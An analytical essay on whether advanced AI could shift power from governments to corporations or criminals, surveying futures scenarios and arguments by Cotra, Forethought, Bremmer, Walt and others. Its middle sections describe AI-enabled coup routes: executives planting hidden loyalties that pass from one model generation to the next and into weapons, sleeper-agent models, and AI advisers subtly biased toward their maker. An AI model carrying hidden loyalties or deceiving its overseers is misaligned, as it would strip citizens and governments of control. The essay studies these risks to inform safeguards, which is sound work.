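# AI, corporate power beyond government control, and organised crime and information warfare in a divided world

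## Where the scenario comes from and what its terms mean

Advanced artificial intelligence could move power away from governments in two ways. Companies that own the most capable systems may grow too strong for any state to control, and the same technology may strengthen organised crime, terrorism, corruption and information warfare while states cooperate less than they once did. Most writers discuss only one of these dangers. The Millennium Project, a non-profit network of futures researchers, covered both in a set of stories about 2050, written to help governments prepare for the effect of automation on jobs.

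The network began in 1996 and works through more than 70 "nodes", local groups of people from government, business, universities and charities. More than 4,500 experts have taken part in its studies, according to The Millennium Project (2026). Jerome Glenn, its co-founder and chief executive, has written about the same two dangers again in later essays.

### Three stories about 2050

The Millennium Project published the stories online in July 2018, with a 2019 copyright date, as *Future Work/Technology 2050 Global Scenarios* (2018). In all of them, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across many kinds of problem much as people do, arrives around the 2030s. They differ mainly in how well governments prepared.

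| | It's Complicated | Political/Economic Turmoil | If Humans Were Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| World workforce of 6 billion | 2 billion employed, 2 billion self-employed, 1 billion in informal work, 1 billion unemployed or in transition | 1 billion employed, 1 billion self-employed, 2 billion in informal work, 2 billion unemployed or in transition | 1 billion employed, 3 billion self-employed, 1 billion in informal work, 1 billion moving to self-employment |
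| Large companies | Power often beyond government control | Hire mercenaries; many have moved to islands and ocean habitats | Employ fewer people and lose power relative to individuals |
| Organised crime | Manipulates government decisions | More than 15% of the world economy | Shrinking |
| Trust | Many people unsure whom or what to trust | Nobody sure | Early-warning systems alert the public to manipulation |

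The phrase about corporate power comes from "It's Complicated", the middling future. One paragraph there mentions criminals manipulating governments and people unsure whom to trust, then adds that giant corporations' powers have "often grown beyond government control". The scenario never explains how this happened. An earlier draft, The Millennium Project's *Three Alternative Scenarios of Work/Technology 2050* (2016), calls this future a business-as-usual projection of trends. The Millennium Project therefore expected corporate power to outgrow government control if nothing much changed.

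The catastrophe is "Political/Economic Turmoil", subtitled "Future Despair". The 2016 draft sums up its world order as "a combination of nation-states, mega-corporations, local militias, terrorism, and organized crime". Much of the story is colour (a lone bioterrorist kills over 125 million people, and crime groups sell nanotech armies), but four of its claims are of a kind that evidence can bear on:

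- Organised crime makes up more than 15% of the world economy.
- Criminals buy and sell government and corporate decisions every day, as they once traded heroin.
- Large corporations employ legions of mercenaries, and many have moved to small islands and ocean habitats for safety.
- No one is sure what or whom to believe.

Only the first of these includes a number, and no calculation is given for it. In the last, *rumours* of information warfare among governments, companies, terrorists, criminals and marketing consultants feed the paranoia in the story, so trust can collapse even where few of the suspected operations are real.

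In this scenario, AI does most of its damage through job losses. Governments fail to plan, unemployment soars, public services falter, and crime families and secret societies grow where the state no longer provides them. In *Three Scenarios for the Future of Work in an AI Economy*, Glenn described to Daniel Faggella how corporate "fiefdoms" and organised crime fill the gap that governments leave. AI also does damage more directly when crime groups set up dummy companies, recruit game programmers through them, and adapt the resulting financial games to steal assets and fix elections. The corporations in the scenario are large, but nothing identifies them as owners of AI.

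Crime reaches its 15% in the scenario partly because the world is divided. Governments never agree on a global strategy against it, and the UN Security Council decays into a place where states and companies gather intelligence on each other. In such a fragmented world order, states cooperate little and nobody enforces shared rules with much vigour. "If Humans Were Free" describes the reverse, with countries cooperating against crime. The International Monetary Fund sets up a prosecution body that ranks crime bosses by how much money they launder, then works down the list, freezing assets and making arrests through Interpol. A lottery among volunteering countries picks each court, and the seized money pays for the system, so it does not depend on governments that criminals could bribe.

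In "Turmoil", average world unemployment passes 15–20% in the early 2020s. Actual unemployment never came near that. A missed date does not refute the scenario, but mass unemployment causes the crime and the private armies in it, and without that they need some other cause.

In Glenn's later summary, AI strengthens organised crime, corruption, terrorism and information warfare together, until democracy and free markets are an illusion. Elections and trade would presumably continue, but bribes and manipulated beliefs would decide the results. In *Work Must Begin Today on Forging International Agreements on Global Governance*, Glenn (2026) describes several parts of this scenario while arguing for global rules. AGI that stays with a few nations, corporations or elite groups could entrench their economic dominance. AI-written propaganda could undermine democratic institutions, and terrorists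 or transnational crime groups could mount large-scale attacks on power grids and financial systems. The scenario still includes joblessness, but AI now also helps the wrongdoers directly.

The word "together" in that summary suggests a loop in which criminals buy officials, those officials protect the criminals, and propaganda hides both. Evidence that AI helps fraudsters would support one link in that loop but wouldn't prove the whole. A damaged democracy is also different from an illusory one. Political scientists use the term democratic erosion for the gradual weakening, without a coup, of elections, courts, the press and other checks on rulers, and a country can recover after some erosion.

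### How people make scenarios, and why they are not forecasts

The word "scenario" has a muddled history. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, found a common core in the existing definitions: a scenario is set in the future, deals with outside forces, takes the form of a story, and is possible and plausible. It is also one of a set of meaningful alternatives. Glenn described scenarios to Faggella in similar terms. He said their purpose is to show how causes and effects lead into the future, so that the result is "a possible story".

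The Millennium Project's *Work/Technology 2050* (2019) describes how the network built its scenarios. Researchers first searched the literature for questions that earlier studies had missed or answered badly. More than 300 futurists, technology professionals and economists from over 45 countries then advised on what the scenarios should consider. The team wrote drafts, and over 450 people reviewed them through a Real-Time Delphi, an online questionnaire in which experts see one another's answers and reasons and can revise their own. People at workshops in about 20 countries used the scenarios to think up responses, and further expert panels rated 94 proposed actions for effectiveness and feasibility.

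So the process tests whether informed people find a story believable and useful. It doesn't assign a probability to any of the stories, and it could hardly do so, since the network's local groups chose the experts and the three futures contradict one another by design. The figures in the stories are also loose. In the 2016 draft of "It's Complicated", bioweapons have killed over two million people in 20 years. The 2018 text raises the toll to at least 25 million in an otherwise almost identical sentence, though nobody had learned anything new about bioterrorism in 2050. The 15% figure for organised crime deserves the same caution.

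The network says it focuses on what to do rather than on how many people will be unemployed by when. Yet in the same document it tells readers that a growing body of AI experts thinks half the world *could* be unemployed by 2050 if political and economic systems stay as they are. Readers can easily remember the number without the condition attached to it.

Among newer scenario sets, the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* starts from two variables: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether a single dominant actor controls development or many actors compete. The fast branch depends on AI systems automating AI research. The strong form of that idea is an intelligence explosion, in which progress becomes rapid and feeds itself once AI does the work of improving AI. The two variables yield five core scenarios with two endings each. It is easier to see which assumption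 produces which outcome than in the 2050 stories. The Millennium Project's own August 2026 study looks only as far as 2035, and its *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* lists a different author for each of its five scenarios, which range from failure to success in governing AGI.

### Four sources of power

Asking whether companies or criminals are gaining power relative to states requires specifying what kind of power is meant. In *The Sources of Social Power*, the sociologist Michael Mann distinguishes ideological, economic, military and political power, and traces how they interact through history. Many writers on AI have borrowed this division.

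Ideological power rests on people's need for shared meaning. *6 Sources of power*, a set of University of Sussex teaching notes on Mann, gives religious institutions as the example. A social media platform whose ranking system determines what millions of people read also has some of it. Economic power comes from organising how people extract, make, distribute and consume things, and corporations are its obvious modern holders. Military power is the mobilisation of violence, whether by an army or a drug cartel's gunmen. Political power is the capacity to make rules for a territory and have officials carry them out, as a tax office or a court does.

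Social theorists had long worked with three of these. According to Hall and Schroeder, in *An Anatomy of Power*, Mann's most distinctive step was to treat military power as a separate fourth source instead of folding it into the state. That step is useful here because both "Turmoil" and real life contain armed groups that are not states, and states that do not control all the armed groups on their soil. The sociologist G. William Domhoff, in Who Rules America's *Studying Power*, stresses that no one type of power has to be the root of the others, and that they combine differently in different times and places. In the P2P Foundation's *Four Power Networks Theory of Michael Mann*, Domhoff quotes Mann's own phrase, "overlapping and intersecting sociospatial networks of power".

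A frontier AI company trains the most capable AI models of its time. It may have great economic power, and it gains ideological power as people put their questions to its models, but it has no army or courts. To overrule a government, it would have to use the power it has to gain political or military power, for example by funding politicians or becoming a supplier the army depends on. The broader term "mega-corporation" covers any company large enough to rival states in money, reach or control of essential services, whether or not a state can still give it orders.

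### Four ways to be beyond control

A company is beyond government control when its own government cannot compel it to act or stop without consequences that government would find unacceptable. Almost any government can send police to a headquarters, so the question is usually whether it would accept the consequences. The definition refers to the company's own government because a small country may have no power over a foreign firm that promptly obeys its home government.

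The plainest case is defiance, in which a government orders a company to shut down a model, the company refuses, and the model keeps running. This version is common in films, and it is the easiest to detect because it leaves a public record of orders and refusals. The mercenaries in "Turmoil" suggest this case, since a firm that can resist the police can also ignore a judge.

A company can also move its headquarters, data centres or legal ownership to a place where the order does not apply. The story's islands and ocean habitats are an extreme form of what firms have long done to reduce their taxes.

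A company can also escape government control by shaping the laws to suit itself and then obeying them. This is a form of state capture, in which private interests shape a state's laws and decisions for their own benefit. It is harder to see than open defiance because a captured government does not issue orders that the company would want to break, so counting broken orders would not reveal it.

In the last route, a company may become so necessary that punishing it would hurt the state more than the offence did. This can happen without ill will from anyone. If the tax office, the hospitals and the air force all run on one firm's systems, a minister who could legally shut that firm down will look for reasons not to. This dependence is hard to tell from ordinary leniency, because in both cases the company goes unpunished.

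A single verdict on whether AI companies are "too powerful" tends to mislead, because different kinds of power need different remedies. Tougher penalties would deter a firm that defies the government, but they would do nothing about a firm the state depends on, where the remedy is a second supplier. Treaties help with firms that move abroad to escape regulation. They are useless against firms that write the rules if the governments those firms have captured negotiate the treaties.

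### Crime, terrorism, corruption and information warfare

The stories tend not to distinguish between these terms, partly because the same people in them do all of these things. The best way to tell the terms apart is by the purpose of each activity.

Organised crime consists of lasting groups that commit serious crimes for profit. Terrorism is violence, or the threat of it, that aims to frighten a population or a government into political, religious or ideological change, though states have never agreed on one legal definition of it. A cartel that bombs a courthouse to stop an extradition is using terror, but it is still a business and will probably stop if the bombing does it more harm than good. A group that kills for a cause may continue even then. Terrorists and organised criminals also want different things from AI. Florida International University's Gordon Institute treats them separately.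 It links terrorists' use of AI to propaganda, drones and the hacking of self-driving vehicles, and describes its use in transnational crime as a contest to outmanoeuvre the police.

Corruption is the misuse of an entrusted position for private gain. Unlike crime and terrorism, it requires an office-holder, but it doesn't require a criminal group. An ordinary construction firm that bribes a mayor is corrupt without being organised crime. State capture is larger in scale because it changes the rules, whereas a bribe buys an exception to one. Capture can also be legal, since it may work through lawful lobbying and campaign money. When criminals trade in government decisions, as in "Turmoil", they do so through corruption, which leads to state capture if it lasts long enough.

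In *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, Glenn defines information warfare as manipulating information that targets trust, without their awareness, so that they make decisions against their own interest and in the interest of the manipulator. He separates it from cyber warfare, which attacks computers, software and command systems. A gang that locks a hospital's files for ransom is therefore committing a cyberattack for profit, not information warfare. Glenn's definition is a little narrow, because some operations aim only to exhaust or confuse people, and some work even though the targets know that somebody is lying to them. A wider definition that covers these cases is the deliberate use of true, false or hidden information to weaken or steer an opponent. It includes true information because a well-timed leak of genuine emails can do as much harm as a forgery.

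In each of these, AI's uplift is what it lets someone do beyond what they could already do with other tools. A chatbot that writes a convincing letter gives a fraudster little uplift if a template from a criminal forum would have fooled the same victim, but a good deal if the letter is in a language the fraudster cannot read. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters. Anyone can download, run and modify it, so the developer cannot cut off a criminal who already has a copy. The Centre for Future Generations nonetheless counts such models as a check on concentrated power, provided that societies build strong defences against their misuse.

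## The view that AI companies will outgrow governments

People were describing technology companies as rivals to states before the current AI boom. In 2021 the political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in "The Technopolar Moment", an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, that a handful of very large technology firms had taken control over societies, economies and even national security from governments. In a summary for a general audience, *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, he wrote that these firms increasingly behave as sovereigns.

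Bremmer means sovereignty over digital space, which the companies built and whose rules they write. They also own a growing share of the systems that governments run on, from cloud storage to payments. His main example is the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Without any government telling them to, Facebook and Twitter removed Donald Trump from their platforms, three payment and shopping companies followed, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, the social network that rioters had used to organise. Bremmer also points out that Microsoft, rather than the National Security Agency, first discovered the Russian hackers who had broken into US government agencies.

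Powerful companies are nothing new. Bremmer replies that even the East India Company worked in physical space and through governments, which stayed at least nominally in charge. (This rather undersells the East India Company, which had its own army and governed much of India.)

"Sovereignty" is a stronger word than Bremmer's examples support. In January 2021 the platforms were choosing which customers to serve, and no government had ordered them to do otherwise, so the episode is poor evidence on whether a company could refuse an order. He concedes that the companies' servers, data centres, money and staff are all on the territory of states and subject to national laws, and he calls the companies' advance partly a policy choice. In the 2021 version of his thesis, which he revised in 2025, governments still have power over the companies but are reluctant to use it. Writers on advanced AI go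 further, describing ways in which a company could take that power away.

### Needing AI for protection against AI

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, gives the shortest complete version of the argument in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026). She argues that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Developers already use AI to find and patch software flaws, because AI can now discover so many of them. Auditors may need AI to spot AI-run fraud, readers may need it to filter very persuasive propaganda, and police may need it to stop assassins who use intelligent drones. Eventually every army would depend on AI to defend it against other armies' AI.

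One danger in such a world is that AI systems escape human control. Cotra thinks this danger is real, but says the situation would be extremely precarious even without it, because perfectly obedient systems would still be following someone's orders.

This first premise could fail if people can defend themselves with less advanced tools. A software patch protects everyone who installs it, including people who could not have written it. A bank can make large transfers wait for a human signature. An older model running on many computers may be good enough to guard against a newer one running on a few. Cotra expects, however, that if one company's AI is far ahead, human institutions and all other AI systems will be hopelessly inadequate against it. Taking Anthropic's model as her example, she writes, "We might be forced to rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude." The first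 premise is therefore frightening only if a large gap opens up between companies, and no such gap exists at present.

### How a three-month lead could grow

Cotra writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, and that their chatbots are fairly interchangeable. This is an informed judgement, as her essay doesn't measure the gap. Cotra does not find the small gap reassuring, as many people would, because an intelligence explosion would speed up AI research so much that a lead of a few months would mean a much larger lead in capability than it does now.

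Suppose, for illustration, that Firm A is three months ahead of Firm B. A "progress-month" is the progress a leading company makes in one month with people doing the research. At normal speed, A leads by three progress-months and still does a year later. Now suppose AI becomes able to do A's research, which speeds up tenfold, and the same happens at B three months later.

| Calendar months after A automates its research | A's lead at normal speed (progress-months) | A's lead at ten times normal speed (progress-months) |
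|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 21 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 |
| 6 | 3 | 30 |

After one month, A has made ten months of progress at the old pace and B has made one, so A's lead grows from 3 months to 3 + 10 − 1 = 12. The lead reaches 30 months when B automates its own research. Both firms then move at the same speed, so the lead stays the same.

In the table, B follows A's path three months late, so A's lead always equals the progress A made in the last three months. If A's work keeps accelerating, the lead keeps growing even though B is accelerating too. If A hits a ceiling and its pace drops back to normal, the lead shrinks to three progress-months within three calendar months. A leader would therefore have a limited time to turn its advantage into something more durable, and a rival only three months behind would offer no protection during that time.

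Leaks would narrow the gap. If an engineer left A after one month and gave B everything it needed to automate its research, the lead would stop growing at 12 progress-months instead of reaching 30, and a thief who copied A's model outright could remove most of the lead. In one of the Centre for Future Generations' fictional scenarios, rivals hire away the leading firm's researchers and learn the secrets behind its breakthrough, and a competitor matches the system four months after it appeared. The scenario is believable, since researchers do change jobs. The proponents' best answer is that automation also leaves fewer people who could leak, because if AI systems do the research, there are fewer engineers for a rival to hire.

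Rivals might also catch up by their own efforts. In *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought allows that competitors could have intelligence explosions of their own. She writes that a company would entrench its lead only if the others started far enough behind or its first jump was large enough. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that a leading company could use a temporary advantage to buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on its competitors, or even sabotage them.

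They also expect fewer competitors. They cite an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and compare frontier AI to a natural monopoly, a business in which high starting costs and low costs for each extra customer tend to favour one large supplier. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of very hard science questions, so the leading group was small but still included more than one company.

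Chips and electricity are a more basic obstacle, because AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If a shortage of chips held the speed-up in the example to twice the normal pace, A's lead would peak at six progress-months, which is not obviously enough to overpower anyone. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar accepted that limits on computing power may slow companies down. She still expects companies to turn money into labour much faster than they do now, because they can copy an AI worker as soon as they have the chips, whereas people take decades to raise and train.

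In the same interview, she said that some dangers of concentrated power remain when progress is slow. But the scenario in which one company secretly builds a robot army requires a very large intelligence explosion, she said, and without one "you won't get that scenario."

### When nobody is left to refuse an order

Even a very large lead in AI gives a company only software. *AI-Enabled Coups* explains how software could overpower a government, starting from the fact that rulers need other people. A dictator needs soldiers who will shoot and officials who will do the paperwork, and any of them might refuse. Mature democracies rarely suffer coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. AI workers could remove that protection, since whoever trains them decides whom they obey.

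Forethought estimates that by 2030 a leading AI company could perhaps run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-level system. Each copy could work around the clock, roughly five times as many hours as a person, so the company would have the labour of 5 to 50 billion people. The estimate assumes that AI will by then need no more computation than a human brain to do the same work. If it needs a hundred times more, the company would have the labour of 50 to 500 million people, which would still be a lot for one company.

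Heads of state and generals could misuse such a workforce as well as company executives could. The route for a chief executive runs roughly as follows:

1. The company replaces most of its researchers with AI systems that follow management's instructions.
2. The chief executive privately tells those systems to make the next generation loyal to him or her, while appearing to serve whoever buys it.
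3. Each generation builds the same hidden loyalty into the one after it.
4. The company's models are the best available, so the armed forces use them to run or design weapons, and the loyalty passes into those weapons.
5. The chief executive gives the order.

Nobody needs to intend a coup in step 1. Some engineers might ask for systems that refuse unethical orders as well as illegal ones, and managers might reject the request because it would slow the work. Planting a hidden loyalty may not be illegal, so a system that refuses only illegal orders could carry out step 2.

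Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goal until they have a chance to act on it. These were laboratory demonstrations, and the deceptions were crude and easy to discover. In April 2025 Davidson and his co-authors thought it would be very difficult to hide a loyalty in a prominent model because so many people would have to do the technical work. Automating that work would remove the need for those people.

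One objection is that careful testing could break the chain at step 4. The authors reply that only the best AI may be able to inspect the best AI, so a military with one dominant supplier would be asking that supplier to vet itself. They recommend that outside auditors get access to models' inner workings and training data, that security rules also apply to senior executives, and that armed forces buy from several independent developers. Another objection is that military procurement is slow. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that this makes her more worried, because an army that delays adopting AI and then rushes in a crisis will have little practice at vetting it.

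A company also has no army of its own, but *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that it could seize power by controlling only part of an automated military. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters persuaded everyone else that the outcome was settled. A company could gain control of automated forces by hacking them or through hidden loyalties built into their AI systems, but only if the military had already handed weapons over to AI.

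In one of the illustrative stories, a company automates its own research and then physical work, raises trillions of dollars, and builds factories staffed by general-purpose robots. All of this is legal and much of it is visible. When the government tries to break the company up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make tiny drones, which neutralise key officials. More has to go right for the company in this story than in the others. It has to get enough chips, power stations and raw materials to supply a huge industrial base, and the government has to watch that base grow and act too late.

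Any plotter would also have to trust the AI. Hadshar gives this as one reason power might stay spread out, since an executive who fears that the systems might turn on their owner has less reason to attempt a coup with them. Forethought agrees that obviously unreliable AI would deter plotters, but argues that AI that hides its own aims would not, and that a coup might succeed before those aims became apparent. Davidson stressed in *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that he does not think anyone at a leading AI company is explicitly planning a coup today. He worries about what people would do if the opportunity arose.

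### Routes that need no army

Hadshar expects force to matter less than Davidson does. Her profile for 80,000 Hours describes three routes to extreme concentration of power, and she thinks a mixture of them is more likely than any one alone. "Power grabs" are the coups described above and similar takeovers. "Economic forces" make some actors so rich that they can influence or bypass existing institutions. "Epistemic interference" erodes people's ability to understand what is happening and to organise in their own interest.

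The most direct economic route for a company is what Hadshar calls outgrowing the world. A company with a monopoly on the best AI might grow faster than everyone else for long enough to own nearly everything. No company today earns as much as 1% of world output. If one did, and then doubled in size each year relative to the rest of the world, it would pass half of world output in the seventh year and 99% in the fourteenth. Its monopoly would have to survive all that time, while governments could tax it, regulate it or help its rivals. Hadshar says there are many complications and that success would take a very concerted effort. She also mentions a race to claim resources in space, and governments that are funded by AI revenue and no longer need their citizens' taxes.

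Interference with people's understanding is harder to notice. AI advisers might favour the company that trained them, perhaps without anyone having planned it. A company could run a separate lobbying campaign for each member of Congress, offering money and expert help with re-election. The simplest method is to keep capabilities secret, so that voters cannot object to them.

Hadshar combines these in a fictional scenario about a company called Apex AI. In 2029 its AI matches human scientists at AI research. The US government, afraid of China, merges all American AI development under one council, and Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's software. When the president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and a rival 60% of the computing power behind US AI, the council's economic models predict a collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped. The models run on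 Apex's technology and are subtly biased in its favour, but nobody outside the company has AI good enough to detect the bias.

In this scenario the company captures the state rather than defying it, which makes it harder to dismiss than the drone army scenario. But it assumes that officials rely on one supplier's advice about whether to restrain that supplier. A government that consulted a second source would have a good chance of noticing that the advice was biased.

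One objection is that almost nobody wants this, including most of today's rich and powerful. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that they might still fail to stop it, because events could move too fast or urgent matters such as war and unemployment could distract them. Those who did notice might struggle to tell a permanent loss of power from ordinary corporate lobbying. The winners could also have enough money to buy off the people best placed to resist. She does not think any of this is certain, and says that a modest intelligence explosion and ordinary regulation, among other things, might keep power distributed.

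### Silicon blackmail

A company might coerce a government without an intelligence explosion. In "Silicon blackmail", an ending to a scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, AI speeds up engineering but cannot yet work as an independent scientist. Power comes from dependence on five American companies, which control the cloud services, phone software and office tools that AI needs to reach its users.

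The scenario begins when the US president effectively bars cloud providers from hosting the training of large open-weight models in both the US and Europe. The European Commission responds with surprise audits and steeper penalties, and two of the five companies suspend their European operations. By 2028 the other three know that European firms have no alternative, so they lobby for weaker rules and hint that they too might leave. The Commission refuses. Within weeks American companies begin pausing services across the EU, and Europe struggles to keep essential digital systems running.

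In the scenario's second ending, a similar threat fails. A European company has trained a competitive model on a European computing cluster. One American firm carries out its threat to withdraw, but the other four stay and Europe copes. The main difference between the endings is whether customers have another supplier.

In "Silicon blackmail", American companies put pressure on a foreign authority while their own government is in dispute with it, and American markets soar. Nobody in the story defies the American government. The story plausibly shows how a company could coerce a state that depends on it, but it gives much less support to the idea that the company could do the same to Washington, which in the story controls the export of advanced chips.

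### Whether governments can react in time

In Cotra's account, a company wins because its AI gets too far ahead. An online essay, *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, puts more weight on how quickly everyone else responds. In the essay's terms, a company reaches "escape velocity" if it passes a self-sustaining level of power before threatened rivals and states can recognise the threat, coordinate and act. Napoleon and Nazi Germany expanded faster than their enemies could combine, then lost once they slowed and even states hostile to each other had time to ally. On this view, a ten-year transition to superhuman AI is much less likely to produce a dominant company than one that takes under four years.

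As evidence that this may be starting, the essay cites Anthropic's annual revenue, projected from its current sales, which rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months. The author sees Anthropic's disputes with the US government and a price war started by Meta as early attempts by others to push back, and thinks those others are still stronger if they combine. Revenue is only a rough guide to power because it measures demand for a company's products, and a government can still tax or break up a company that earns $47 billion a year.

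The essay also mentions a belief among some Anthropic staff that only one company will remain, but the origin of this account is doubtful. According to Xataka's *La IA tiende a concentrar el poder*, the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast in August 2026 that several people had told him Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted that Anthropic might end up as the only private company in the world. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic called this completely false, and Baker withdrew the claim.

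Amodei's public statements are milder, though still unusual for someone in his position. He said in an interview that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had gathered in a few AI companies, "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). During the August dispute, he blamed this concentration on the economics of the technology (The Tribune, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei rejects claim AI regulation would concentrate power*). He argued that advanced models need enormous amounts of computing power, and that publishing open-weight models does not solve the problem while a few firms hold most of the chips.

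In *The Adolescence of Technology*, however, Amodei worries less about AI companies seizing power than about governments doing so. He is most worried about the Chinese Communist Party, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, and only then companies like his own. He thinks companies mainly lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would need to do would be illegal or at least very suspicious, but that they could use their products to manipulate their many millions of users. An AI executive has an obvious interest in ranking companies last, but the lack of legitimacy and infrastructure he cites is also what makes the physical part of the coup scenarios so demanding.

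Cotra proposes two rules to stop a leading company from outgrowing governments. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally, so that no one could keep the strongest AI private. They would also have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly changing this. An outside body would check that companies follow both rules. She prefers these rules to keeping several companies level, which is hard to engineer and leaves each less time for safety.

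The first rule would shorten a lead only if it took effect quickly. In the invented example, a firm working at ten times normal speed that released each model two months late would still be 20 months of normal progress ahead of its customers. One reader of the essay, Linch, doubted that the problem would arise in this form. Linch thought it much more likely that the US government would partly or fully nationalise the AI companies, and that the executive branch would then control when they released models and what they trained those models to value.

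## The view that governments will keep control or merge with the companies

Linch's guess about nationalisation rests on the premise, shared by many political scientists, that a state will not let a company outgrow it. Some who accept this premise expect governments to keep giving orders that companies obey. Others expect the two to become so entangled that it is hard to tell which side gave an order.

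### What companies get from states

Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, replied to Bremmer in *Foreign Policy* within three weeks, writing that "the smart money would be on states over technology". His main argument, reprinted in Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won’t Remake the Global Order* (2021), is that companies depend on privileges that only states can grant. Limited liability means shareholders can lose no more than they invested, and legal personhood lets a company own property and sign contracts. Section 230 of an American communications law protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. A legislature that granted these privileges can withdraw them.

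Walt also points to loyalty and force. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and during the 2008 financial crisis, people turned to governments for help, not to the heads of Apple or Google. Citizens in nearly every country will go to war if the state asks them to. And the Chinese firm Huawei suddenly could not get the chips it needed because a government had blocked the sales.

Comparisons of size tend to hide this dependence. World Politics Review's *Big Tech Won't Run the World*, another reply to Bremmer, addresses the common claim that many corporations are "colossal" next to small countries. People who say this often compare a company's market value with a country's GDP. This exaggerates the company's relative size, because market value is what investors would pay for all of its future profits, while GDP is what a country produces in one year. A government can also tax the company,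 which has no equivalent power.

In late 2022 Daniel Drezner, who teaches international politics at Tufts University, tested Bremmer's thesis against the year's news in *"Technopolarity" Is Not a Thing*. He argued that capital depends on the state at least as much as the state, as Marxists say, depends on capital. The American government limited sales of chip technology to China even though the limits hurt Apple and Intel. An insider at TikTok said the Chinese government would rather see the company die than let an American firm buy it. Elon Musk, who had just bought Twitter, accepted that the EU's new law on online platforms would apply to it.

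Some of Drezner's evidence is now out of date. He mentioned Meta's falling share price and Musk's struggles at Twitter as signs of weakness, but Meta recovered and Musk went on to have more political influence than almost any other businessman. Share prices are also a poor guide to sovereignty. The chip rules are better evidence, because a government imposed them on its own country's companies, which complied even though the rules hurt their business.

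Walt and Drezner were writing about social networks, phones and online shops. Walt's point about force depends on soldiers who obey governments, and Forethought's coup scenarios don't have those soldiers. Walt and Drezner's replies to Bremmer's 2021 essay are therefore strong, but they hold against the later arguments only if governments act before companies control the weapons.

### Taking over in time

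Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in June 2024 that the American government would keep control of AI. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. AI would improve each year until something frightened officials, such as a model that helps novices make bioweapons, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the leading laboratories. Officials would then class AI with nuclear weapons. He argued that no democracy lets a chief executive command such weapons, so the companies would "voluntarily" merge their efforts, Congress would pay for the chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He did not think the state had to own anything, and compared the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

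Aschenbrenner's evidence that governments can move this fast comes from history. In early 2020 American politicians went from dismissing Covid to shutting down the country within weeks, and Congress spent more than a tenth of GDP. The atomic bomb took longer. Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for research, and the full-scale effort began in December 1941. Aschenbrenner finds it reassuring that the government did eventually act. But two years would be a very long delay if AI research had sped up tenfold in the meantime. Everyone could also see Covid filling hospitals, whereas a company can keep its best model secret.

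The idea found official support when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI", as *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) recounts. At the end of 2026, the leading companies had not merged and none belonged to the state, though Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed.

One objection is that most military technologies never needed a Manhattan Project. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, written by someone who works at an AI start-up, considers which step in building AGI the United States could stop China from reproducing. The software built around a model is a poor candidate, because a few engineers can write it in a few months. If the hard step is making advanced chips, the government can block it with export controls without taking over an AI company.

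Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note labelled work in progress, gives a more general reason to expect governments to prevail over companies. It supposes that one project, run by a company, a government or a group of governments, builds AGI first and that a large intelligence explosion follows. It argues that a company would be the least likely of the three to end up ruling the world, because its government starts with far more force, can monitor it, and can take it over or threaten to. Nobody within the country could do this to a government project, although foreign states could threaten war or withhold parts for chipmaking.

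This fits with Forethought's work on coups, since "least likely" is a comparison and the danger from a company could still be serious. The argument depends on monitoring, which an executive who secretly trains models to be loyal to him is trying to defeat. The officials who would have to catch him know less about the models than he does.

The note also makes a separate argument that governments *should* lead, because nobody designed corporate boards to control political power. The first AGI would probably obey either the chief executive or the company's governing bodies, and even if it kept obeying the governing bodies, the largest shareholders would be in charge. Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies with fixed shares of the vote, so that if one government turned authoritarian, the others could oppose it. If the first project is private, Forethought expects the state to step in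 anyway, hastily and without allies.

### China, where the party directs the companies

China is the clearest case of a state that controls its companies. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that there is little question that the Chinese Communist Party sets the long-term strategy and steers private companies towards it. Under China's policy of military-civil fusion, the army quickly gets technologies that have both civilian and military uses. Segal counts the stable relationship between the state and companies among China's advantages. He sees no such stability in the United States, where private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024 and the government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025.

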